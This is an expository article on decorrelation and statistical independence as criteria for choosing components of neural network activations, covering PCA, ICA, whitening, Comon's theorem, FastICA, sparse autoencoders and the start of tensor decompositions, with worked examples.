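# Decorrelation and statistical independence as criteria for separating components in neural networks

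## What does it mean to choose components by decorrelation?

Decorrelation and statistical independence are criteria for choosing how to split data into parts. In neural network research, the data are usually activations. An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one point for one input. To understand a network, researchers often split these vectors into components. Each component consists of a direction in the space of activations and a score for every input, which measures how strongly that direction is present. Researchers hope that each component will stand for something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. But infinitely many splits reproduce the same activations equally well, so choosing among them requires a rule other than accuracy. One old family of rules favours components whose scores are uncorrelated or, more strictly, independent.

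### Many splits, one fit

Suppose a researcher runs N inputs through a network and records d numbers for each. Set side by side as columns, these vectors form a matrix X with d rows and N columns. A decomposition into k components writes X as a product DS. The columns of D are the k directions, and each row of S holds the scores of one component over all the inputs. Now take any invertible k × k matrix M and insert it, together with its inverse, in the middle:

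X = DS = (DM⁻¹)(MS)

The right-hand side has new directions and new scores, but the product is the same. If DS only approximates X, the new pair approximates it with the same error.

Suppose one component tracks cats, with score s₁ along direction d₁, and another tracks cars, with score s₂ along d₂. We could replace them with a component that has score s₁ + s₂ along (d₁ + d₂)/2 and one that has score s₁ − s₂ along (d₁ − d₂)/2. The new pair reconstructs every activation exactly as the old pair did, so reconstruction error gives no reason to prefer either. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the same example to explain what should count as a feature, the field's word for a property of the input that a network represents: "cat" and "car" look like features, while their sum and difference look like mixtures.

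In some parts of a network, the network's behaviour does not determine which coordinate axes to use. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can multiply all of a model's word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words) by a random invertible matrix and multiply the weights that follow by its inverse. The model then behaves exactly as before, although its coordinates are completely different. They therefore say that such a space has no privileged basis, meaning that nothing gives its coordinate axes a special role.

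### Uncorrelated, independent, orthogonal

The covariance of two scores a and b, E[(a − E[a])(b − E[b])], is the average over the data of the product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. When the covariance is zero, the scores are uncorrelated, and a linear function of one predicts the other no better than a constant does. Independence is a stronger condition, which requires the joint distribution to be the product of the separate distributions, p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), so that knowing one score does not change the distribution of the other.

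Let x take the values −1, 0 and 1 with equal probability, and let y = x². The means of x and xy = x³ are both zero, so the covariance of x and y is zero. But x and y are not independent, because x completely determines y. For example, both are zero with probability 1/3, whereas independence would require 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. Covariance doesn't detect this dependence because it measures only linear relationships.

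Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, gives an example that bears more directly on the choice of components. The data lie on the four points (−1, 0), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (0, 1), each equally likely. The two coordinates are uncorrelated by symmetry but not independent, because when the first is −1, the second must be 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees puts the points at the corners of a square, and the new coordinates are both uncorrelated and independent. Requiring independence therefore rules out the original axes, which decorrelation alone does not. The two criteria are equivalent for jointly Gaussian variables, which, as Hyvärinen notes, are always independent when uncorrelated.

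Two directions are orthogonal when their inner product is zero, which doesn't depend on any data. People often confuse orthogonality with decorrelation and independence, perhaps because all three suggest that components don't interfere with each other. The axes of the individual neurons in a layer are orthogonal by construction, but the neurons' activations can still rise and fall together over a set of inputs. Conversely, two components can have independent scores even when their directions are not orthogonal, such as (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart.

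Principal component analysis (PCA) requires both orthogonal directions and uncorrelated scores. Its directions are the eigenvectors u₁, u₂, … of the activations' covariance matrix C. Because C is symmetric, these can be chosen to be orthogonal, and the covariance between two different scores is then uᵢᵀCuⱼ = λⱼuᵢᵀuⱼ = 0 for i ≠ j, where the eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance along uⱼ. If the variances all differ, only one set of directions meets both requirements, apart from signs. This uniqueness depends partly on requiring orthogonality, and the variables that generated the data may not correspond to orthogonal directions.

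Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the data are a linear mixture of sources, the true underlying variables. It looks for directions that make the scores as independent as possible, and these directions need not be orthogonal. Most ICA algorithms first whiten the data with a linear transformation that makes all coordinates exactly uncorrelated, with variance one. They then look for independence, which is a stronger condition than decorrelation.

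### Where the idea came from

PCA is the oldest of these methods. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Karl Pearson in 1901 and Harold Hotelling in 1933. It also describes an early use on neural networks. In 1991, Jeffrey Elman applied PCA to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to track how they changed as the network processed a sentence word by word.

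One reason to think independence might matter for representation came from neuroscience. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays between sense organs and brain recode their messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. In the definition he took from information theory, messages with average information H and duration T sent down a channel of capacity C have redundancy 1 − H/(CT), the fraction of the capacity that the information doesn't fill. Two nerve fibres that fire together waste capacity because one partly repeats the other. Removing all such repetition makes the elements of the code independent.

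Barlow (1989) later argued in *Unsupervised Learning* that a representation with independent elements helps learning by making it possible to form associations with logical functions of the elements as well as with the elements themselves. When elements are independent, the expected frequency of any combination is the product of its parts' frequencies, so an animal can notice when a combination occurs more often than expected. A few years later, researchers explicitly hoped that independence would yield meaningful units. *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* describes training units so that each is as hard as possible to predict from the others, which should encourage every unit to pick its own "abstract concepts" out of the input.

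Engineers came to independence through a different problem. *Separation of sources* (Jutten, 2024) traces the work to 1982, when Jutten, Jeanny Hérault and Bernard Ans were talking with neuroscientists about how vertebrates decode movement. Receptors in the muscles register both position and speed, and the nerve fibres that lead to the brain carry a mixture of the two. The problem was how to recover each signal without knowing how they were mixed. It is now called blind source separation, and *Introduction* (Jutten and Comon, 2010), which opens their handbook on the subject, dates its first formulation to 1984. Hérault and Jutten assumed only that the sources were independent, but Sejnowski observes in *Preface to ICA* that constraints on the sources' distributions are also needed.

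In *Redundancy reduction revisited* (2001), Barlow still held that redundancy matters, because animals use it to learn about regularities in their surroundings, but he gave up his earlier emphasis on compression. One reason was that the two human optic nerves contain about two million fibres, while the primary visual cortex alone has perhaps a billion neurons, so capacity seems to increase between the eye and the cortex. He also argued that a compressed code, with many neurons active at once, makes it hard to count how often any particular thing occurs, and that the brain needs codes in which different inputs share few active elements. Anyone who justifies decorrelation by pointing to the brain needs to address these objections.

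### What there is to decompose in a network

Three kinds of object in a neural network can be separated into components this way. Word embeddings are already a data matrix, with one vector per word. A layer's activations form a data matrix once collected over many inputs. A layer's weights are also a matrix or a larger array, although *Tensor Methods in Computer Vision and Deep Learning* (Panagakis, Kossaifi and colleagues, 2021) describes decomposing them mainly as a way to make networks smaller and faster.

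A layer's activations already come divided into components, its neurons, but many neurons do not work well as units of explanation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In the small language model that the paper studies, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

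The most popular explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has only n orthogonal directions, but the number of almost orthogonal directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give every feature its own direction, with some interference, in which one active feature looks like slight activity in others. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, because rarely active features are seldom active at the same time.

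*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colour. It represents red, green and blue as three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). A dark red made of one third red and no green or blue lands on (1/3, 0). So does a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 and the vertical parts cancel. The two colours therefore can't be distinguished by their position alone. If at most two of the three colours can be present at a time, the salmon is ruled out and each remaining point corresponds to only one colour. The paper's theorems extend this to many dimensions for features that are either on or off. With well-spread directions and a suitable threshold, the active features can be identified with high probability when their expected number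 is up to the order of d/log n, for n features in d dimensions. A guarantee for every possible combination holds only up to the order of √d.

Networks can learn such arrangements through training. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were dense, it kept the two most important ones at right angles, much as PCA would, and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

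PCA and ICA in its standard form, which Hyvärinen states for equal numbers of sources and measurements, return at most d components from d-dimensional activations. If large networks also represent more than d features in superposition, these methods cannot recover them all. But polysemantic neurons do not prove that superposition is present, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arise from sparse regularisation (a penalty on activity during training) or from noise. Bricken and colleagues give a simple example in which one binary neuron helps predict which of four equally likely tokens comes next. If it fires for token A alone, the average loss is (3/4) ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for both A and B, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training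 therefore favours the neuron that responds to two tokens, even without superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder chooses

The sparse autoencoder (SAE), which has become the usual tool for this job, settles the choice among splits by sparsity. It is a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. Given an activation x, its encoder computes the scores

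f(x) = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)

where Wₑ is a matrix of learned weights, b and bₑ are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its score, to give x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty λ Σ |fᵢ(x)| on the total size of the scores. The penalty pushes most scores to zero, and a larger λ makes the code sparser at the price of a worse reconstruction. The directions usually have to keep length one. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, the SAE could shrink every score and lengthen every direction to match, and so escape the penalty without becoming any sparser. Some newer versions do without the penalty and simply keep the k largest scores.

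Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. The loss has no term for covariance or independence, so two dictionary entries may have strongly correlated scores, or point in nearly the same direction, as long as the total loss is low.

| Method | Orthogonal directions | Uncorrelated scores | Independent scores | Components from d dimensions |
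|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | required | required | not required | at most d |
| ICA, standard form | not required | required by most algorithms | as far as possible | at most d |
| SAE | not required | not required | not required | usually many more than d |

### Three hopes for a component

People trying to understand the network want three things from a split. First, they want to be able to describe each component, by saying what the inputs with high scores have in common and predicting which new inputs will score high. Second, they want the components to differ in meaning, so that a list of a thousand doesn't just repeat a few dozen ideas. Third, they want the network to use each component, so that changing its score changes what later layers compute in a way that fits the description. Bricken and colleagues give similar criteria for a good decomposition. They say it should be possible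 to interpret both when a feature is active and what its effects are, and that the features together should account for much of what the layer does. They do not list distinctness separately.

None of this follows from a statistical criterion, starting with the ability to describe a component. An ICA algorithm returns directions for any data, even pure noise. It usually starts from a random point and improves step by step, so it may also stop at a poor solution. Hyvärinen therefore recommends rerunning it on resampled data and from new starting points, and trusting the components that recur. This filters out accidental results but doesn't ensure that people can describe the components that remain. Barez and colleagues allow that a network may represent things for which people have no words.

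Distinctness seems closer to what independence provides, but distinct meanings and uncorrelated scores do not always go together. Let x be −1 for a hostile text, 0 for a neutral one and 1 for a friendly one, all equally common, and let x² record whether the text shows feeling. The two scores are uncorrelated, as computed above, although their meanings overlap. "Written in Korean" and "mentions Seoul" have different meanings, but they will be correlated in almost any collection of text. A method that requires uncorrelated scores cannot return both unaltered.

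The matrix X records what a layer computed but not how later layers use it. If the layer's output passes only through a weight matrix W, and Wd = 0 for some direction d, then scores along d can have a large variance and be independent of all the others without affecting the network's output. SAEs have the same limitation because their training does not measure effects on later layers. Bricken and colleagues can therefore use those effects afterwards as a separate check on the features. The check is needed because, as Barez and colleagues warn, many of the features that SAEs extract may be illusory or have no causal role.

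## Why is decorrelation not enough, and what does independence add?

Requiring uncorrelated scores rules out most of the splits that fit a set of activations equally well, but infinitely many remain. A small example shows which ones. Two independent sources, s₁ and s₂, each take the values +1 and −1 with equal probability, so the pair (s₁, s₂) falls on each corner of a square with probability 1/4. Suppose a layer with two neurons represents s₁ along the direction (1, 0) and s₂ along (1, 1). The activation is then x = (s₁ + s₂, s₂), which maps the square to a parallelogram with corners (2, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (−2, −1). The task is to recover s₁ and s₂ from these points without knowing the two directions.

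In general, x = As, where the columns of the mixing matrix A are the directions of the sources. We can give every source a variance of one, because dividing a source by a constant and multiplying its column of A by the same constant leaves x unchanged.

### The rotation that decorrelation leaves open

Subtract the mean from every activation and let C = E[xxᵀ] be the covariance matrix. It factors as C = UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular eigenvectors of length one and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variances along them. If none of these variances is zero, we can define V = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ and z = Vx. Multiplying by V turns the data onto the principal axes, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation and turns the data back. Since UᵀU is the identity matrix I, the new covariance is

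E[zzᵀ] = VCVᵀ = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ · UΛUᵀ · UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ = I

so the coordinates of z are uncorrelated and have variance one. This is whitening.

Multiplying the whitened data z by any orthogonal matrix Q (a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection) gives scores y = Qz with covariance QIQᵀ = I, so the scores are still uncorrelated. Conversely, if a matrix W produces uncorrelated scores of variance one, then WCWᵀ = I. This makes WV⁻¹ orthogonal, so W is V followed by such a rotation. Decorrelation therefore narrows the choice to rotations of the whitened data but can't select among them.

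Whitening is still useful because it turns an arbitrary unknown matrix into an orthogonal one. The whitened data z = (VA)s and the sources s both have covariance I, so (VA)(VA)ᵀ = I. An n × n matrix has n² unknown entries, while an orthogonal one has only n(n − 1)/2 free parameters, so Hyvärinen describes whitening as solving half of the problem. For a layer of 512 neurons, the other half still consists of 130,816 angles.

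In the two-neuron example, the rotation is a single angle. Whitening sends the four points to (3, 1), (1, −3), (−1, 3) and (−3, −1), all divided by √5. The parallelogram becomes a square again, but rotated about 26.6 degrees clockwise from the original. We can't recover this angle from the covariance matrix, which is the same however we turn the square.

Statisticians met this problem in factor analysis long before it came up in neural networks. Factor analysis explains many measurements by a few hidden factors, and when those factors are Gaussian, they can be rotated in the same way. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, treat this "factor rotation" as the basic obstacle that ICA removes. They call a model identifiable when different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data.

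### When decorrelation does suffice

Uncorrelated scores are enough in one special case, which Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022) state as a theorem about a trained network's embedding space in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* The theorem applies if the sources are uncorrelated, their variances are all different and nonzero, and A is orthogonal, so that the sources lie along perpendicular directions of length one. Any orthogonal transformation that makes the scores uncorrelated, such as PCA, then recovers the sources up to order and sign.

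Suppose the sources keep their own variances, collected in a diagonal matrix Σ. The covariance of the activations is then AΣAᵀ, and the perpendicular columns of A are its eigenvectors. PCA's directions are unique when the variances differ, so they must be these columns. PCA therefore depends on differences in variance to separate the sources, and whitening removes those differences.

If the two ±1 sources lay along perpendicular directions of equal length, their variances would be equal and every direction would be an eigenvector, so PCA could not identify the right pair. Even with unequal variances, PCA could not recover the actual directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), because they are not perpendicular. On the parallelogram, it returns directions at about 32 and 122 degrees, while the sources lie at 0 and 45. Leemann and colleagues call orthogonality a strong condition. For example, the tiny network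 that Elhage and colleagues trained to store five features in a pentagon does not satisfy it, because neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart.

*Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (Comon, 1994) describes ICA as an extension of PCA because PCA imposes independence only "up to the second order". This means PCA uses only the part of independence that covariances can express, and has to rely on orthogonal directions for the rest.

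### What covariance misses

Turn the true axes by 45 degrees and the two scores become

u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2

The pair (u, v) falls on the four points of Hyvärinen's earlier example, scaled by √2. The scores are again uncorrelated but dependent, since one is zero exactly when the other is not. As a result, E[u²v²] is 0, whereas independence would require it to equal E[u²]E[v²] = 1.

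We can also detect the rotation by looking at one score at a time. Each source takes two values, but u takes three, −√2, 0 and √2, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, so its distribution is closer to a bell shape. By the central limit theorem, sums of many independent variables tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so a mixture of sources usually looks more Gaussian than the sources do. We can therefore try to find the sources by searching for the directions along which the data look least Gaussian.

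The simplest measure of this is excess kurtosis. For a score with mean zero and variance one, it is

kurt(y) = E[y⁴] − 3

which is zero for a Gaussian. For s₁ it is 1 − 3 = −2. For u, the fourth power is 4 half of the time and 0 otherwise, so the excess kurtosis is 2 − 3 = −1. At an angle θ from the true axes it is −2(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), or −2 + sin²(2θ). It climbs from −2 at a true axis to −1 halfway between the two, then falls back to −2 at the other. The whitened coordinates, at 26.6 degrees, have an excess kurtosis of −1.36. Turning the axes until this number is as extreme as possible recovers the sources.

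*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) proves that maximizing the absolute value of excess kurtosis finds a source among any number of independent sources of variance one, as long as they don't all have zero excess kurtosis. A combination with weights w₁, w₂, … whose squares sum to one has excess kurtosis Σ wᵢ⁴ kurt(sᵢ). The sum of the fourth powers is at most one, and equals one only if a single weight is ±1 and the rest are zero. The absolute value of the kurtosis is therefore largest only at a true source. The other sources appear as lower peaks, which can be found by searching only in directions perpendicular to those already found.

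However, excess kurtosis can be zero even when a variable is not Gaussian. For example, a score might equal zero with probability 1 − 2p and take the values a and −a with probability p each. Forré computes its excess kurtosis as (1 − 6p)/(2p). This is −1 at p = 1/4, as in the rotated example, and 47 at p = 1/100, when the score is rarely active. At p = 1/6 it is exactly zero, although a variable with three possible values is not Gaussian. If every source had this distribution, kurtosis would be zero in all directions and could not guide the search.

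The kurtosis of a standardised score y equals E[(y² − 1)²] − 2, so it measures how far the values lie from +1 and −1. People often describe it as a measure of heavy tails, but it rises when probability moves inwards towards zero as well as when it moves outwards into the tails. Its lowest possible value is −2, because the average of a square can't be negative, and only a variable with two equally likely values reaches that minimum.

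### Comon's theorem

Comon's theorem gives a general result with no condition on kurtosis. Suppose that the sources are independent and have non-zero variances, that at most one of them is Gaussian, and that the mixing matrix is invertible. Then any linear transformation of the data with independent outputs recovers the sources, up to order, sign and scale. The directions can meet at any angle, and the variances may be equal. Leemann and colleagues restate the theorem for directions in a network's embedding space.

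Comon showed that independence is enough to separate linearly mixed independent sources if at most one of them is Gaussian. He derived this from a theorem that Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s. If two linear combinations of independent variables are independent, then every variable with a non-zero weight in both is Gaussian. Therefore, if the scores found after whitening are independent, each non-Gaussian source can contribute to only one of them. A single Gaussian source must then take the one perpendicular direction that the others leave free.

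A more direct proof looks at the curvature of the log density. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* uses this idea, as does the following version, which Hyvärinen and colleagues give for sources with smooth densities. After whitening, any candidate scores y are related to the sources by an orthogonal matrix B, so that y = Bs. Because the sources are independent, the log density of y is a sum of one term for each source, Σ log pᵢ(sᵢ). Its matrix of second derivatives with respect to y is

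B · diag(h₁(s₁), …, hₙ(sₙ)) · Bᵀ

where hᵢ is the second derivative of log pᵢ. If the scores in y are independent too, their log density is also a sum of terms that each involve only one score. All mixed second derivatives are then zero, and the whole matrix is diagonal.

The columns of B and the coordinate axes are both eigenvectors of the same matrix. If the values hᵢ(sᵢ) all differ at some point, the eigenvectors are unique up to order and sign, so B can only reorder the sources and flip their signs. Such a point exists for non-Gaussian sources because their curvature varies from place to place.

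The log density of a Gaussian is a parabola, so its curvature is constant, and it equals −1 when the variance is one. One such source does not prevent separation, since we can choose points where the other sources have different curvatures. Two Gaussian sources with variance one always share the curvature −1, so the eigenvectors in their plane are not unique. The same ambiguity appears in the density of whitened Gaussian data, which is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2) and depends only on the distance from the origin. Every rotation gives independent scores, so even perfect knowledge of the distribution would not identify the true axes.

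ICA can still identify the non-Gaussian directions when several sources are Gaussian. Forré presents a more general theorem about data with two different decompositions into independent sources. Any direction that appears in only one decomposition must have a Gaussian source, so the non-Gaussian directions are the same in both. However, Leemann and colleagues point out that popular generative models, such as variational autoencoders, often have a Gaussian embedding space, so ICA can't separate their components.

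The theorem also assumes that the sources mix linearly. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe a construction for the nonlinear case that Darmois published in 1952. Given two continuous variables x₁ and x₂, it replaces x₂ by its rank among the data points that share the same x₁, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. This fraction is spread evenly over the interval whatever the value of x₁, so it is independent of x₁. The construction also works if x₁ is first replaced by almost any function of both variables. Nonlinear transformations can therefore produce independent scores in infinitely many ways, nearly all of them unrelated to the sources. If the data form a time series, their structure over time can sometimes make it possible to identify the sources, even Gaussian ones if the mixing is linear.

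The sources must also be independent, which is a strong assumption for concepts such as a person's height and weight. *Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) replaces full independence with a weaker condition on the sources' cumulant tensors, which are arrays of higher-order statistics, and still obtains a similar guarantee.

### How independence becomes non-Gaussianity

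Comon's theorem tells an analyst to look for independent scores but not how to measure independence. The standard measure comes from information theory. The entropy of a score with density p is H(y) = −∫ p(y) log p(y) dy, and it is higher the more unpredictable the score is. The total correlation of n scores is

T(y₁, …, yₙ) = H(y₁) + … + H(yₙ) − H(y)

where H(y) is the entropy of all the scores taken together. For two scores this is their mutual information, a name that Hyvärinen uses for any number of scores. Total correlation is never negative, and it is zero only if all the scores are independent. If we think of entropy as the length of the shortest code for a variable, total correlation is the length saved by coding the scores jointly instead of one by one. It therefore measures the kind of redundancy that Barlow thought the senses remove.

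Negentropy measures how far a distribution is from a Gaussian. Among all variables with a given variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so the difference

J(y) = H(Gaussian with the same variance) − H(y)

is never negative and is zero only for a Gaussian. Unlike kurtosis, it has no blind spots.

After whitening, these two measures turn out to be closely linked. Let y = Qz for an orthogonal matrix Q. A rotation doesn't change the joint entropy, so H(y) = H(z). Each score has variance one, so its entropy is the entropy h of a standard Gaussian minus its own negentropy, H(yᵢ) = h − J(yᵢ). Substituting both into the definition of total correlation gives

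T(y₁, …, yₙ) = [nh − H(z)] − [J(y₁) + … + J(yₙ)]

The first bracket is the same for every rotation, so the rotation that makes the scores as independent as possible is the one that maximizes their total non-Gaussianity. An algorithm can search for this rotation by estimating the distribution of each score separately, without estimating the joint distribution of all the scores, which would be infeasible for hundreds of neurons.

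Hyvärinen uses the example of two independent sources, each distributed uniformly between −√3 and √3. Each has variance one and a negentropy of about 0.176 (using natural logarithms), so their joint negentropy is about 0.353, and the total correlation at the true axes is zero. Turning the axes by 45 degrees gives each score a triangular distribution with a negentropy of about 0.023. The total correlation is then 0.353 − 0.046, or about 0.307.

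The derivation requires exactly uncorrelated scores. Without that constraint, total correlation has an additional term that depends only on the correlations between scores and vanishes when they are all zero. Minimising the whole expression could then produce scores that are slightly correlated but more non-Gaussian. If the data fit the model perfectly, allowing correlation gains nothing, because the true sources are uncorrelated, but real data never fit perfectly. In *Dependence, Correlation and Gaussianity in Independent Component Analysis*, Cardoso (2003) calls the constraint "somewhat arbitrary" and analyses how total correlation, correlation and non-Gaussianity relate without it.

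Some methods test for independence with less computation. *Continuous-Time Signal Decomposition* (Azmoodeh, Subramani and Smaragdis, 2025) describes independence as notoriously hard to measure because it involves statistics of every order. The paper replaces the covariance E[yᵢyⱼ] with E[φ(yᵢ)yⱼ], where φ is a nonlinear function such as tanh, and trains a model to bring this quantity close to zero for every pair of different scores. The paper presents this test only as a heuristic, and the ±1 sources illustrate why. The table uses φ(y) = y³ and gives entropies in bits.

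| Angle from the true axes | Covariance | Excess kurtosis of each score | E[y₁³y₂] | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 26.6° | 0 | −1.36 | 0.48 | 2 |
| 45° | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The nonlinear covariance detects the dependence at 26.6 degrees but not at 45 degrees, where y₂ differs from zero only when y₁ is zero. With tanh, it would also be zero at 45 degrees. Total correlation identifies the true axes, but it would be hard to use in a search. At almost any wrong angle, however small the error, each score takes four different values, so one score is enough to determine both sources and the total correlation is the full 2 bits. Kurtosis changes smoothly with the angle, so a search can use it to find the true axes. Total correlation doesn't jump this way when the sources have continuous distributions, but estimating the entropies from samples is still difficult.

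### FastICA, step by step

FastICA, which Hyvärinen developed with Erkki Oja in the late 1990s, searches for non-Gaussian directions in whitened data. It replaces negentropy with an approximation,

J(y) ≈ c · (E[G(y)] − E[G(ν)])²

where c is a positive constant, ν is a standard Gaussian variable and G is a fixed function that is not quadratic. Choosing G(y) = y⁴ brings back kurtosis, which is very sensitive to outliers. In a sample of 1,000 values, a single value of 10 adds 10 to the average fourth power, which is only 3 for a Gaussian. Hyvärinen therefore recommends functions that grow more slowly, such as log cosh y, to which the same outlier adds less than 0.01. The algorithm itself uses the derivatives g = G′ and g′. For log cosh y, g is tanh.

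1. Subtract the mean activation from every activation.
2. Whiten the result to obtain z. Dropping the directions with very little variance at this point often reduces noise.
3. Pick a random vector w of length one. Its score for each data point is wᵀz.
4. Compute w⁺ = E[z g(wᵀz)] − E[g′(wᵀz)] w, using averages over the data.
5. If other components are already known, subtract from w⁺ its projections onto their vectors.
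6. Divide w⁺ by its length to get the new w.
7. Stop if the old and new w have an inner product close to 1 or −1. Otherwise, return to step 4.

The update in step 4 comes from Newton's method. At a peak of E[G(wᵀz)] among vectors of length one, the gradient E[z g(wᵀz)] must point along w, so E[z g(wᵀz)] − βw = 0 for some number β. Newton's method would solve this equation by inverting a large matrix, E[zzᵀg′(wᵀz)] − βI, at every step. Because z is white, FastICA approximates the first term of this matrix by E[g′(wᵀz)]I. The matrix is then a multiple of the identity, which is trivial to invert. Simplifying eliminates β and gives the formula in step 4, which has no step size to tune.

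In the running example with G(y) = y⁴, each update cubes the weight of each source in the current score and multiplies the result by that source's excess kurtosis, ignoring constant factors. Suppose we start from the first whitened coordinate, (2s₁ + s₂)/√5, which contains the sources in the ratio 2 to 1. The first update makes the ratio 8 to 1, the second 512 to 1, and the third more than 134 million to 1. Hyvärinen calls this cubic convergence. Because the kurtosis is negative, the sign of w flips with every update, so step 7 accepts −1 as well as 1. If w started at exactly 45 degrees, the ratio would stay at 1 to 1, but a random start has zero probability of landing on exactly that angle.

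Step 5 stops the search from finding the same source again. In whitened data, the covariance of the scores wᵀz and vᵀz is wᵀv, so keeping the vectors perpendicular keeps the scores uncorrelated. Finding components one at a time favours the early ones, since each later vector must be perpendicular to all those before it. Updating all the vectors at once avoids this. If they are the rows of a matrix W, replacing W by (WWᵀ)^(−1/2)W after each round makes them perpendicular without favouring any. The final scores are y = Wz, and the columns of V⁻¹Wᵀ are the directions in the original activation space. These directions are generally not perpendicular, because undoing the whitening changes the angles between them. In the example they are (1, 0) and (1, 1) again.

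All this assumes accurate averages, which can take an enormous amount of data to estimate in high dimensions. Recovery that a theorem guarantees with unlimited data may therefore fail with a finite sample. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) hid one non-Gaussian direction in d-dimensional data and measured how many samples FastICA needed to find it. With about d² samples, which is enough for the best efficient methods, FastICA did no better than a random guess. With d⁴ samples it succeeded within a few steps, and the paper's theory confirms this poor scaling. For a layer of 512 neurons, d² is about 262,000 and d⁴ is about 69 billion, more than eight times the number of activations that Bricken and colleagues used to train their SAEs. These figures ignore constant factors, and activations with many strongly non-Gaussian directions may need far fewer samples.

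ICA has worked on real measurements whose sources were known. Hyvärinen describes an experiment in which 122 sensors recorded the magnetic fields around a person's head while the person blinked, moved their eyes from side to side and bit their teeth together. A digital watch lay a metre away. FastICA separated the blinks, the eye movements, the heartbeat and the muscle activity from biting. After the researchers filtered out slow changes, it also separated the watch's signal. Biting appeared as two components, apparently because it involved two sets of muscles. Conditions were close to ideal, because the sources were physically separate processes and magnetic fields add up at each sensor.

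A network's activations may not be linear mixtures of independent sources. In that case, independent component analysis still returns directions along which the data look far from Gaussian. Statisticians search for such directions deliberately, using a method called projection pursuit. The directions may well be interesting, but Comon's theorem doesn't guarantee that they correspond to any sources.

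### What stays arbitrary, and why the number of components is limited

Even a perfect result leaves three things open. For any reordering P of the sources and any diagonal matrix R that rescales them or flips their signs,

As = (AP⁻¹R⁻¹)(RPs)

The right-hand side has the same form as the left and fits the data equally well, and its sources are just as independent. The order in which an ICA algorithm lists its components is therefore arbitrary, whereas PCA components can be ranked by variance. The sign of each component is also arbitrary. If a component has high scores for French text and low scores for German text, another run may give German the high scores and French the low ones, so describing a component requires looking at both its highest and lowest scores. Researchers usually fix the scale by giving each component's scores a variance of one, and the length of the component's direction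 then indicates how much it contributes to the activations.

Decorrelation alone also limits the number of components. If k scores are linear functions of d activations, and k is greater than d, then some combination of the scores, Σ cᵢyᵢ, is zero for every input and so has zero variance. But if the scores were uncorrelated, its variance would be Σ cᵢ² Var(yᵢ), which is greater than zero unless some of the scores are constant. There can therefore be at most d uncorrelated scores, whatever the network represents. SAEs avoid this limit because their encoders are nonlinear and their scores may be correlated.

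We can drop the requirement that scores be linear functions of the activations and assume only that more than d independent sources generated the data. The condition of at most one Gaussian source doesn't carry over to this case. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024) works out exactly when the data determine the mixing matrix. But knowing the directions is no longer enough to find the scores, because a matrix with more columns than rows has no inverse. This is why dark red and salmon landed on the same point in the earlier colour example.

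## How do tensor methods use independence, and how far can it be relaxed?

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, so a vector is a tensor with one index and a matrix is a tensor with two. A tensor with three indices can hold the activity of every neuron at every time step in every trial of an experiment. Tensor decompositions are often unique where matrix decompositions are not, which makes them useful for choosing components. The higher-order statistics of a data set also form tensors, and zeros in these tensors show which kinds of dependence are absent. Statisticians have used these patterns of zeros to work out how much dependence the sources can have before their directions become ambiguous.

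### Why a third index removes the ambiguity

The canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition writes a tensor as a sum of R components, each of them a product of one vector per index:

Tᵢⱼₖ = Σᵣ aᵢᵣ bⱼᵣ cₖᵣ

In the example, aᵢᵣ is how strongly neuron i takes part in component r, bⱼᵣ is the component's strength at time j, and cₖᵣ is its strength in trial k. The tensor's rank is the smallest R that gives an exact fit. Psychometricians and linguists arrived at the method separately, under the names CANDECOMP and PARAFAC, according to *Tensor Decompositions for Signal Processing Applications From Two-way to Multiway Component Analysis* (Cichocki, Mandic and colleagues, 2014).

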